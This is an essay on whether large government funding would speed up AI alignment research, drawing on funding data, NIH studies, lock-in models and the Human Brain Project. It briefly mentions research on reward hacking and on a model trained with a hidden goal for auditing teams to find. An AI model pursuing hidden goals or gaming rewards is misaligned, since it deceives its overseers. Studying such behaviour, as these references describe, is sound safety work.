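In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, based on the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of 67 active organizations. He found that the number was growing by 21% a year, which would bring it to about 760 by December 2026. A commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his previous count, partly because he had changed his method, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher. That would make it between 1,100 and 1,500 today. Another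 commenter thought that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, so alignment may still be falling behind.

These figures leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. By one automated count, safety papers made up 8.3% of those accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, compared with 1.5% at three such conferences in 2023. Most of the 2026 safety papers had no visible connection to established safety organizations or their funders.

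The supply of money has changed even more. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and recruitment in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization. It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman bring other leading mathematicians into the field, and approved that grant 12 days after first speaking to him.

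The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million from all the main philanthropic funders in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some grants twice, and much of the money will go to policy work or be spread over several years. Even so, $1.8 billion is at least three times the spending implied by the whole field's 2025 headcount.

Lack of money is therefore no longer the main thing holding the field back. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that when Coefficient Giving makes one fewer hire, tens of millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five good organizations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The post's author did not discuss those five but gave general reasons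 why a good group may still be short of money. It may want to depend less on one funder, it may have a less valuable use for the money than rival projects do, or it may be waiting for review. The last reason supports the claim that staff are short, but the second is an ordinary judgment that the next dollar would achieve less there.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise expects that much of the new money could take years to spend. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, and both are recruiting, so they have reasons to stress the shortage of people. But a government agency would need the same kind of people to choose its projects and could not hire them as quickly as a foundation.

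Experienced researchers are scarce too. By one estimate, fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 new safety researchers in 2026. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But each senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners, so organizations prefer to hire people who need little help.

Computing power can partly make up for this. AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing known failures such as sycophancy, and a funder can quickly pay for more agents. That makes Aschenbrenner's third premise stronger than it was in 2023, but only for problems where an agent can see a score.

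### Wentworth's argument against public money

John Wentworth, the independent researcher who doubts that money alone can speed up the field, took a much harder line in a LessWrong discussion, saying he would choose no funding over public funding. He described what he thought would happen if a government spent $100 billion a year.

Wentworth begins by arguing that a field's standards depend more on its typical researchers than on its best ones, because ideas spread when typical researchers like them and repeat them. Before psychologists discovered that many of their famous results did not replicate, he says, the best of them knew enough statistics to recognize a bad study. The typical psychologist did not, so bad studies became famous. He later expanded this point in *The median researcher problem*.

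A large increase in funding would then change the typical researcher. Wentworth expects more than 90% of the field to become projects that are about alignment in name only. The people running these projects would soon be reviewing papers and grant applications, and would favor work like their own. Politicians could not tell these projects from real alignment research, so they would defer to the field's recognized experts, but by then the newcomers would have chosen those experts.

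One critic asked Wentworth to name any good research that public money would have prevented. Wentworth called this the wrong question and told a story about a farmer who makes a leprechaun show him which tree hides its gold. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree and goes home for a shovel, but when he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Similarly, Wentworth argued, good alignment research might continue under public funding, but new researchers and outside funders would have trouble finding it.

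He thinks that cancer research had this problem too but made progress anyway because clinical trials eventually exposed treatments that did not work. Alignment research has no comparable test for the systems that worry him most.

Wentworth did not claim to know that public money would do harm in this way. Leaving aside its effect on capabilities, he was confident only that the benefit would be at most a tenth of what the budget suggests, and he was unsure whether there would be any benefit at all. At the upper end of that estimate, ten times the money would still nearly double the field's speed. If it would naively bring ten times the progress, the gain is nine times the present rate, and a tenth of that is 0.9. That would be terrible value in most fields, but a government that expected dangerous systems within a few years might pay for it.

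### How well the argument holds up

Wentworth's account of cancer research is weak. He guessed that a tenfold cut in cancer funding might leave its benefits roughly the same, because cancer treatments fail in clinical trials more often than treatments for other diseases. But they may fail more often because cancer is harder to treat.

The claim about typical researchers is more plausible but depends on the field. A commenter on *The median researcher problem* observed that an average engineer can see whose aircraft flies and will copy that person. Another commenter remembered a researcher who, before the replication crisis, admitted that most work in their field had shaky foundations but saw no way to change that. If that was common, the problem was what researchers had to do to keep their jobs, and smarter people would not have fixed it.

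Citation studies offer a rough test. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* traces the question of whether science depends on elite or ordinary scientists to a 1972 paper by Jonathan and Stephen Cole. They found that leading physicists mostly cited other leading physicists, which suggests that the best researchers can find one another's work even in a crowded field. But citations measure popularity, and the psychology studies that later failed to replicate had also been popular.

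In the original exchange, critics also pointed out that machine learning makes rapid progress despite being a huge field with a great deal of public money. Wentworth answered that alignment's most dangerous problems are the ones on which researchers get poor feedback, since people can usually deal with a danger they can see coming. If the whole field moved to problems with good feedback, it would neglect the most dangerous ones. I think each side is right about a different part of the field. Machine learning is a good guide to what money would do for research on sycophancy or reward hacking, because researchers can measure those, but we can infer little from it about research on supervising systems that are more capable than people.

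Another critic doubted that private funders choose any better. After talking to them, he concluded that they mostly go by superficial signs and seldom study the technical details. Wentworth thought that existing funders at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was popular. That advantage has probably shrunk. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Experts also struggle to agree on alignment proposals, even after discussing them.

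The same critic gave France as an example of what public money can do. By his count, French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the highest prize in mathematics, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. He credited France's many secure, publicly funded posts, which let able people follow their own judgment. A third participant objected that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The objection is fair, but the French example still shows that a government can pay for many researchers without telling them what to work on.

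### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from under $14 billion a year to about $27 billion. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe supports more money for science but concludes that this surge hurt American life scientists. Universities responded by training more scientists and expanding and building laboratories. Then the budget stopped growing, and more scientists had to compete for money that bought less each year. The success rate for grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

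The share of grant applications that the NIH funds has fallen further since its budget doubled. In Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, a former official who oversaw the agency's outside research discusses why it once funded 60% of applications and now funds 10%. That decline began decades before the doubling, so the doubling can explain only part of it.

Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied 14,547 scientists to see whether the extra money changed the research itself. He matched scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling with similar scientists who had not yet won one, and did the same for scientists who won their first grant towards the end of the doubling. He used the difference between winners and non-winners to estimate what a grant added in each period, then compared the two estimates.

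The later winners published 14% fewer papers over the next five years than predicted from the earlier results. Their papers drew 16% fewer citations and were 9% less novel, measured by how often they combined subjects that nobody had combined before. The average grant had also grown by about $40,000 a year, and after he allowed for this, the shortfall in papers rose to 20%.

This decline supports Wentworth less than it seems to, because its cause was different. Lerchenmueller found no sign that the NIH had begun to fund systematically worse projects. The decline came mainly from the best scientists, whose output fell 1.7 to 3 times as much as that of the others. He thinks that when grants became easier to get, these scientists no longer needed a daring proposal to win one and chose safer work.

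The later winners did much of their research after 2003, when the money had stopped growing and they had to worry about renewing their grants, which could also have made them cautious. If so, the damage came from ending the increase abruptly, and a steadier budget might have avoided it.

The study also measures output per scientist. If each grant winner produces 14% fewer papers, a funder needs about 16% more winners to get the same total. The doubling could therefore have increased total research while making each dollar less productive. For alignment, the practical concern is how fast funding grows. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in one year, while the NIH budget took five years to double.

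### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

To produce results within a few years, a program has to persuade established scientists to change what they work on, because it can't rely on newly trained people alone.

The NIH regularly sets money aside for topics that scientists have neglected and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to find out how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. He measured how closely each invitation resembled a scientist's earlier papers and looked at who applied. This let him compare how much the familiarity of the topic and the amount of money each affected whether a scientist applied.

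Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than money. An invitation in the top 1% for similarity to a scientist's past work had roughly 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). A modest change of topic (one standard deviation on Myers's scale) had as much effect as a fourfold change in expected funding. In Myers's example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

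An earlier version of the paper put the cost of redirecting one scientist at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). At that price, $1 billion a year would redirect about 1,000 established scientists, which is more than McAleese's count of everyone in technical AI safety. The price in AI could be higher, since leading companies pay their researchers very well. It could also be lower, because a capabilities researcher who moves to alignment can often keep using the same models and tools, though moving to develop a theory of when human supervision breaks down would be a bigger change.

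Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the cost. But many scientists went back to their old interests when the grant ended, according to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the earlier version of the paper. Short-term alignment funding could have the same result.

### What additional grants produce

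*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the most encouraging evidence. It estimates how many patents drug and biotechnology companies obtain because of NIH money. A simple comparison of funding and patents would mislead, since the government may spend more on subjects that are already promising.

They got around this by using a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists score applications by field, and each institute then funds the applications for its diseases in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. In some years, more applications than expected from a particular disease and scientific field land just above the cutoff, so that area gets a windfall that is close to random. The team traced the effect of these windfalls by linking grants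 to the papers they supported, and papers to the patents that cited them. They also counted patents in related areas that did not cite NIH work, in case public money was replacing private research.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This result bears directly on the dispute over alignment because the method measures what borderline applications produce. On average, those applications had real value, though a skeptic would expect them to be nearly worthless.

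The result still doesn't transfer easily to alignment. The windfalls were small compared with a Manhattan Project for alignment, and they went to investigator-led research. Biomedical companies can also use laboratory tests and clinical trials to find out which published ideas are worth using. A patent is some evidence that a company found a use for the research, and nobody has an equivalent measure for work on supervising superhuman systems.

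### When alignment money advances capabilities

Half of those extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was for. Such spillovers are a benefit in medicine, but in alignment research, a discovery that turns out to be useful elsewhere may make AI systems more powerful. Wentworth was unsure whether public money would help or harm alignment research itself, but once he included its effect on AI capabilities, he expected the overall result to be harmful.

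Government funding for alignment research could end up advancing AI products and capabilities. Companies could describe ordinary product work as safety research to qualify for a grant, and few officials could tell the difference. Genuine alignment research can also improve products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Researchers whom the government trains in alignment may later take better-paid jobs building more capable models.

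Wentworth thinks private funders have better incentives, but they have run into the same problem. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to influence its approach to safety. OpenAI later did more than any other company to start the current AI race. A commenter on the recruiting post wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

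The damage a government program would do depends mostly on what it funds. AI companies already spend far more on capabilities than anyone proposes to spend on alignment, so a few billion dollars diverted to capabilities would not change their pace much. A single good idea could matter more than the money, as human feedback did for ChatGPT. Ways of detecting hidden goals seem fairly safe to fund. Better ways of training models to do what people want are much more likely to improve products, but they also include many of the methods that now reduce known failures. I find Wentworth too confident that the overall effect would be negative, but it easily could be if the government does not separate the two kinds of work.

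### OpenAI's four-year mission

One company has already tried something close to a mission program for alignment. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team, which Aschenbrenner joined, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining work.

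OpenAI said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other experts. The mission had a deadline, but its success would therefore be judged by expert opinion rather than an objective test, and experts disagree about what a solution would be.

The team's best-known result came in December 2023. The researchers trained GPT-4 on error-prone answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its weak supervisor, and with an extra technique it about matched a model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for learning which chatbot answers people prefer. Later researchers built on this experiment, including those who gave the problem to AI agents. OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant program for outside researchers, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

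The team lasted ten months. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

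This is weak evidence about what a government program would achieve. As with fusion, the sponsor announced the goal but did not provide the resources, so nobody found out whether the plan would work. Ten months is also too short to judge a four-year effort, and the team ended partly because of a fight over who ran the company. A government program would not have to compete for computers with a product its sponsor was selling.

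A government program would have to compete with other public spending, and Congress abandoned its fusion budget almost as quickly as OpenAI abandoned its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. The team's idea of using AI to do alignment research has outlasted the team. Jan Leike, who co-led it, went to Anthropic, where AI agents now do some alignment research. Anthropic has not set a public deadline for this work or promised it a share of the company's computers.

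## How large funding can fix a field on one approach

OpenAI's Superalignment team committed to a single plan, but most alignment researchers worked elsewhere and could continue with their own ideas when the team collapsed. A government program several times the size of the whole field would leave fewer researchers outside it to do so. Critics fear that such a program would cause lock-in, where an approach keeps its lead because of past investment, even if another would have turned out better.

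A field can concentrate on one approach without being locked in. Fusion laboratories had a good reason to switch to the tokamak in 1969, because a British team had just confirmed how well it worked. One way to tell a justified choice from lock-in is to ask whether a newcomer with all of today's evidence, but no staff, equipment or contracts, would pick the leading approach. If so, the choice is probably justified. The test is imperfect because the leading approach has usually had the money to produce most of the evidence, and nobody can observe what its rivals would have achieved with the same money and time.

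### A model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how people who each make the best choice available can end up with a worse technology. He published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) and gave a fuller account in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies compete for users, and each improves as more people adopt it. Users arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology suits them better at that moment and keep it for good. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but nobody can predict the order they arrive in.

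The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose that half of all new researchers value approach B at 10 and approach A at 6, while the other half have the opposite preference. Each person already working on an approach adds 0.1 to its value, because colleagues share tools, give advice and understand one another's papers. If *a* people work on A and *b* people work on B, a newcomer who prefers B compares 6 + 0.1*a* with 10 + 0.1*b*. They will choose A if 0.1(*a* − *b*) is more than 4, which means A leads by more than 40 people. From then on, every newcomer chooses A, so its lead grows with each arrival.

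Without a program, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The lead eventually passes 40 in favor of one approach or the other, after about 1,700 arrivals on average. A program that hires people before anyone else arrives can change each approach's odds of winning or push the lead past 40 immediately.

| The program's first hires | A's lead | Chance that A takes over the field |
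|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 20 people for A | 20 | 74% |
| 50 people for A | 50 | 100% |
| 25 people for each | 0 | 50% |

The third result is the same whatever A's merits. Fifty people is also a small number. The 2025 catalog of alignment research estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on one whole branch of interpretability.

This may leave everyone worse off. Suppose each colleague in B would have added 0.2, because B had more room to improve. With 50 people, B would have been worth 20 to the researchers who prefer it and 16 to those who prefer A. A with 50 people is worth only 15 to those who prefer it. But nobody finds out, because each newcomer compares an approach that has 50 people with one that has none.

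The later a sponsor notices the problem, the more it costs to fix. A bonus slightly above 1 will attract B's natural supporters when A leads by 50, but the bonus has to exceed 16 when A leads by 200. Arthur points out that a small subsidy won't revive the excluded technology, while a large one can drive out the leader instead of restoring a balance.

An even split keeps the lead at zero, so newcomers continue to follow their own judgment. But it only postpones lock-in, and the sponsor has to keep watching the balance. It also produces less if A is better. Suppose each researcher's work on A is worth 10 units, plus 0.1 for every person working on A, and work on B is worth 6 plus the same bonus for every person working on B. Fifty people on A would produce 750 units, while 25 on each would produce 525, or 30% less. Even 50 people on B would produce 550, slightly more than the split, because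 they would all help one another.

A sponsor who splits the money between approaches gives up results now to learn which approach to expand later. This is worthwhile if somebody can measure which approach is improving faster. In a field with no ground-truth signal, the sponsor gives up the same results but may learn little. The split then mainly preserves expertise in the other approach.

The model exaggerates the danger if additional colleagues eventually stop making an approach more attractive. If only the first 30 colleagues add anything, A can gain at most 3 points, which isn't enough to overcome B's natural advantage of 4, so both approaches survive. Arthur accepts that technologies can share a market in such cases. Science also rewards people for being first, so an approach becomes less attractive in one respect as it gets more crowded.

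His best-known example is also disputed. He calls the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient" and cites a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35% faster. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went back to the typing tests and found little reliable evidence that Dvorak was better. It is much harder to show that the losing technology was better than to show that an early lead lasted.

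### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more relevant case, because a government program created the early lead. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to carry away heat and slow neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) traces this to the US Navy, which developed light-water reactors for submarines. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and by the time other types were ready, it was too well established to displace.

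In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate rather than light-water ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The Navy had good reasons to choose light water, since a submarine needs a compact reactor and Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the program, wanted one quickly. A power station on land has plenty of room, but the first large American plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, still used a design adapted from one for an aircraft carrier, and Rickover's group supervised the work.

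Cowan says that light water is considered inferior to other reactor types, but this is less certain than the history he gives. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had serious trouble with it. Construction of the Dungeness B station began in 1965, and it first supplied electricity in 1983. Canada did better with heavy-water reactors and still runs them. Its example suggests that a country willing to keep paying for its own design could avoid the lock-in, and that the alternatives to light water were at least workable.

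The Navy chose well for its own purpose, but others then used the result for a different one. Alignment researchers similarly worry that methods companies developed to improve chatbots may become the standard way to align much more capable systems simply because they are already the most widely used.

### How research money creates a lasting lead

Research programs fix a field on one approach mostly by training people in it. A doctoral student learns the supervisor's methods and usually builds a career on them. Myers found that scientists' choice of which grants to apply for depended much more on their familiarity with the topic than on money, so it is expensive to move them once they have specialized. If a program trains 500 people in one approach, its next call for proposals will attract many applications to continue that approach.

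Equipment matters less for alignment than it did for fusion. Livermore's mirror machine could test only one kind of reactor, whereas a data center can run almost any experiment on an AI model. The more specialized investments in alignment research are in software, training datasets, and agreements that give researchers access to a company's models.

Benchmarks are the nearest equivalent of a technical standard. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Similarly, a benchmark becomes more useful as more teams report scores on it, because each team can compare its method with more of the others. A researcher who studies a problem without a benchmark has to persuade readers that the problem is real before showing any progress on it. AI agents may strengthen this effect, since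 they need a score to work with. For example, nearly all the agents that Chen and colleagues assigned to work on sycophancy tried versions of one published technique.

Review panels can also protect an approach, because the people who succeeded with it become the experts who judge the next applications. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested how far leading scientists keep others out. The study identified 452 prominent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their narrow research areas with similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive.

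After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than the comparison predicted. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and within about five years they had made up for the whole decline. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by roughly 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers did not increase. They mostly addressed the area's central questions but drew on earlier research from outside it.

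Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leader. The leaders themselves don't seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. But after a leader died, fewer outsiders came in where the leader's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Entry also seemed to be weaker in tight-knit areas and in those built around a narrow set of techniques.

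Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organize research differently. Alignment is much younger than biomedicine, and no one has run a similar study of it. The 8.6% increase also suggests that these areas were already partly open to outsiders. Still, alignment is a small field with a few large funders, so a government that recruited its reviewers from the leading teams could easily create the conditions in which outsiders found it hardest to enter.

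Large contracts also make an approach politically harder to abandon. *Entrapment in large technology systems*, a study of a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, concludes that close ties between producers and the state can keep an inferior technology going long after it should have ended. The study also concedes that nobody would invest in a risky technology without firm commitments. The American contractors who saved their artificial heart funding in 1988 with the help of two senators had based their plans on such a commitment.

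### The Human Brain Project

The European Union came close to fixing part of neuroscience on one approach in 2013, when it launched the Human Brain Project, which was to last ten years and cost about €1 billion. The project's founder, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade.

Markram had been working towards this since 2005 in the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a piece of rat brain with about 100,000 neurons. Many neuroscientists thought a simulation of the whole human brain was premature. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that scientists had no detailed map of the connections between neurons to build the simulation from and, above all, had proposed no biological hypotheses for it to test. Supporters answered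 that critics had once attacked the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological obstacles.

Some doubters joined anyway, including the two of them, because they did not expect another opportunity on this scale and hoped to influence the details later. They had little chance to, because the European Commission had given nearly all the power over design and management to one institution and three principal investigators, two of whom worked there. In 2014 the leaders announced plans to drop the project's research on cognition, and the 18 scientists leading it resigned.

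On July 7, 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), supported large public investment in brain research but criticized the project's "overly narrow approach". More than 800 people eventually signed.

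The signers also had some leverage because the Commission planned to provide only about half of the money. Outside scientists were supposed to raise the rest from national governments and other sources, and the signers threatened to boycott that part. A mediation committee of 27 scientists then reviewed the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body, Physics Today reported. The project brought back research on cognition, opened some of its budget to competition and chose more limited goals.

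The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating the whole brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Its scientists had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and simulation software. They had also begun a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether a computer model of each patient's brain could help surgeons find the source of the seizures.

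People who know the project well disagree about whether that was a good return. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), an expert panel's glowing review for the Commission, credits the project with more than 3,000 publications and a "transformative impact" on several fields. Frégnac, who had stayed in the project, called its output fragmented and told *Nature*, which first published the Scientific American article, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain". Almost any program of that size would produce thousands of papers, so the count is weak evidence for the original plan. The shared data and software are more convincing, and they resemble the virus supplies that were the most useful product of the American cancer virus program.

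The reorganization prevented lock-in but did not give the project a clear direction. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved in the project, complained that it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. A sponsor that pays for many approaches still needs a way to choose among questions, or it will get unrelated results.

### What a large program would favor in alignment

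A large alignment program that began in December 2026 would probably put much of its money into training methods that reduce known failures. These methods have benchmarks, AI agents can work on them day and night, and an official could report progress to Congress every few months. Tools for monitoring models would also be well funded, because companies need them and already have teams that could expand.

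Work on the hardest problems would be at a disadvantage. A researcher who spends three years studying when human supervision fails, what it means for a model to intend to deceive, or whether ten separate safety tests share the same flaw may produce only an argument. Reviewers could reasonably prefer a proposal that promises a measurable result, but if they always do, the field will gradually lose the people who know how to work on these harder problems.

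The disagreement that Baig and colleagues found among safety researchers is some evidence that alignment researchers have not settled on one view of what good work is. It also makes the first round of funding especially important, because a program's early direction could depend on who happened to be on the first panel, the kind of small event that decides the outcome in Arthur's model.

A research field's favored approach can change quickly. In his 2023 proposal, Hammond expected many of the government's new data centers to serve mainly as "a jobs program for mechanistic interpretability research", according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That was a sensible choice at the time, but the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned away from trying to explain a whole model. A government that had spent several billion dollars on laboratories and contracts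 for that purpose would have found it much harder to make the same change.

These changes are also evidence that interpretability was not locked in, since two of its leading teams voluntarily gave up an approach they had invested in for years.

### Whether companies already steer the field

The main reply to this concern is that alignment research has always had a dominant sponsor. AI companies employ many of the researchers, own the most capable models and decide who may study them. They also have commercial reasons to prefer some questions to others. If they already steer the field, public money could widen it by paying for work that no company needs, as Hammond argued.

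There is good evidence that commercial needs influence alignment research. They helped spread reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now prefers projects that could affect safety fairly soon. This is sensible for a company that releases several models a year, but it excludes much basic research. Some researchers also complain that training programs prepare newcomers mainly for well-paid company jobs.

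In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or no papers on three subjects: models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems designed from the start to be safe. They did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on these. They were too pessimistic about the first subject, since Anthropic has trained a model with a hidden goal and had other teams look for it. Companies also keep some research secret, so a count of papers can miss work.

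Other evidence suggests that the field depends less on companies than this reply assumes. Most safety papers at the leading 2026 conferences apparently came from outside the established organizations, and philanthropists now pay for some unusual projects, such as recruiting leading mathematicians. But mathematicians and university researchers still need a company's permission to study the most capable systems.

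None of these figures shows how alignment researchers divide their time among approaches. The catalog of research agendas lists many, but most researchers could still be working on only a few of them. The best available evidence therefore supports a limited version of the reply, which is that companies strongly influence research that needs their newest models and have much less influence over theory and experiments on open models.

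Whether public money would widen the field depends on who decides how to spend it. Hammond wanted the existing alignment organizations, including the big AI companies, to have significant input into the program's priorities, or even to run it. Kraprayoon would make companies members of the consortium, which would need their computing credits and models. Both arrangements would help a government get expertise and equipment it lacks, but they would also give the organizations that set the field's current direction a say over the money meant to broaden it.

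## Starting now, waiting or proceeding in stages

A government could accept that much of alignment research is unready and that a large program might cause lock-in, but still start one because a better program might come too late. This argument from urgency has three premises: very capable AI may arrive within a few years, researchers may not have solved alignment by then, and a wasteful program is better than a late one.

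### How much time there may be

The first premise has become easier to defend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

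These forecasts change quickly. Three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given only even odds of such a researcher arriving before 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that moves by a year or more within months could also move back. METR's own estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

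Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agrees that AI is accelerating AI development but calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the prime minister reading that passage to a parliamentary committee. The premise requires only a serious chance that very capable AI will come soon, so this uncertainty does not undermine it.

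The second premise is less controversial. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. That is a good reason to want more alignment research, but it doesn't yet suggest that a directed program would produce it.

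### When a wasteful program beats a late one

The third premise depends on how wasteful an early program would be and how late a delayed one would be. Suppose a government has $10 billion for a directed program. If it starts today, 20% of the money pays for useful work, or $2 billion. If it prepares for two years first, the share rises to 50%, or $5 billion. Nobody has measured either percentage. If today's program is certain to finish in time, waiting is better only if the later program has more than a 40% chance of finishing in time, because 40% of $5 billion is $2 billion.

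A program started today might also finish too late. If it has a 60% chance of finishing in time, it is worth $1.2 billion on average, and the later program needs only a 24% chance of finishing in time to be worth as much. The comparison therefore depends on how much the delay reduces that chance.

Suppose both programs take equally long once they start, and each year there is a fixed chance that dangerous AI arrives and makes further work useless. The risk added by waiting is then the chance that it arrives during the two extra years.

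| Chance each year that it becomes too late | Chance of getting the two extra years | Useful work if the program waits | Useful work if it starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | $4.1 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | 64% | $3.2 billion | $2 billion |
| 37% | 40% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | 25% | $1.3 billion | $2 billion |

Allowing for the time the program takes would shrink the last two columns by the same proportion, so it would not change which is larger.

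Starting now is better than preparing first if the danger is above about 37% a year. Lifland and colleagues give a range of 35–65% for a period of just over a year, so someone who accepts their forecast has good reason to start now. Someone who thinks the danger is closer to 10% a year should prepare first.

But if dangerous AI arrives that soon, a large program may be too late even if it starts today. The Manhattan Project took almost three years with wartime powers. Britain's Alignment Project, a far smaller fund, took seven months from its launch to name its first recipients. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, only work that can begin within weeks is likely to help. The case for starting a very large program immediately is strongest if the program can finish before dangerous AI arrives, but would not if it started two years later.

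The illustration also assumes that wasted money does no harm. If the harm from the wasted $8 billion cancelled out the benefit of $1 billion of useful work, the later program would need only a 20% chance. The illustration further assumes that the benefit always grows in proportion to the amount of useful work. If a partly aligned system is still dangerous, $2 billion of useful work might achieve nothing.

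The useful share can rise to 50% only if somebody spends the two years developing tests, trying out small projects and finding good reviewers. If the government just waits, the share may still be 20% in 2028.

The percentages would also differ between alignment problems. Researchers can already see which methods work on known failures such as sycophancy, so there is little to gain by waiting. For supervising systems more capable than people, the useful share may stay low for years unless somebody finds a ground-truth signal.

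### False confidence and faster capabilities

If a program fails and everyone knows it, a government can still keep dangerous systems off the market. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a worse outcome, in which researchers produce a convincing but mistaken argument that a system is safe, and a company deploys it. The paper is about research by AI agents, but some of its reasoning applies to any large program.

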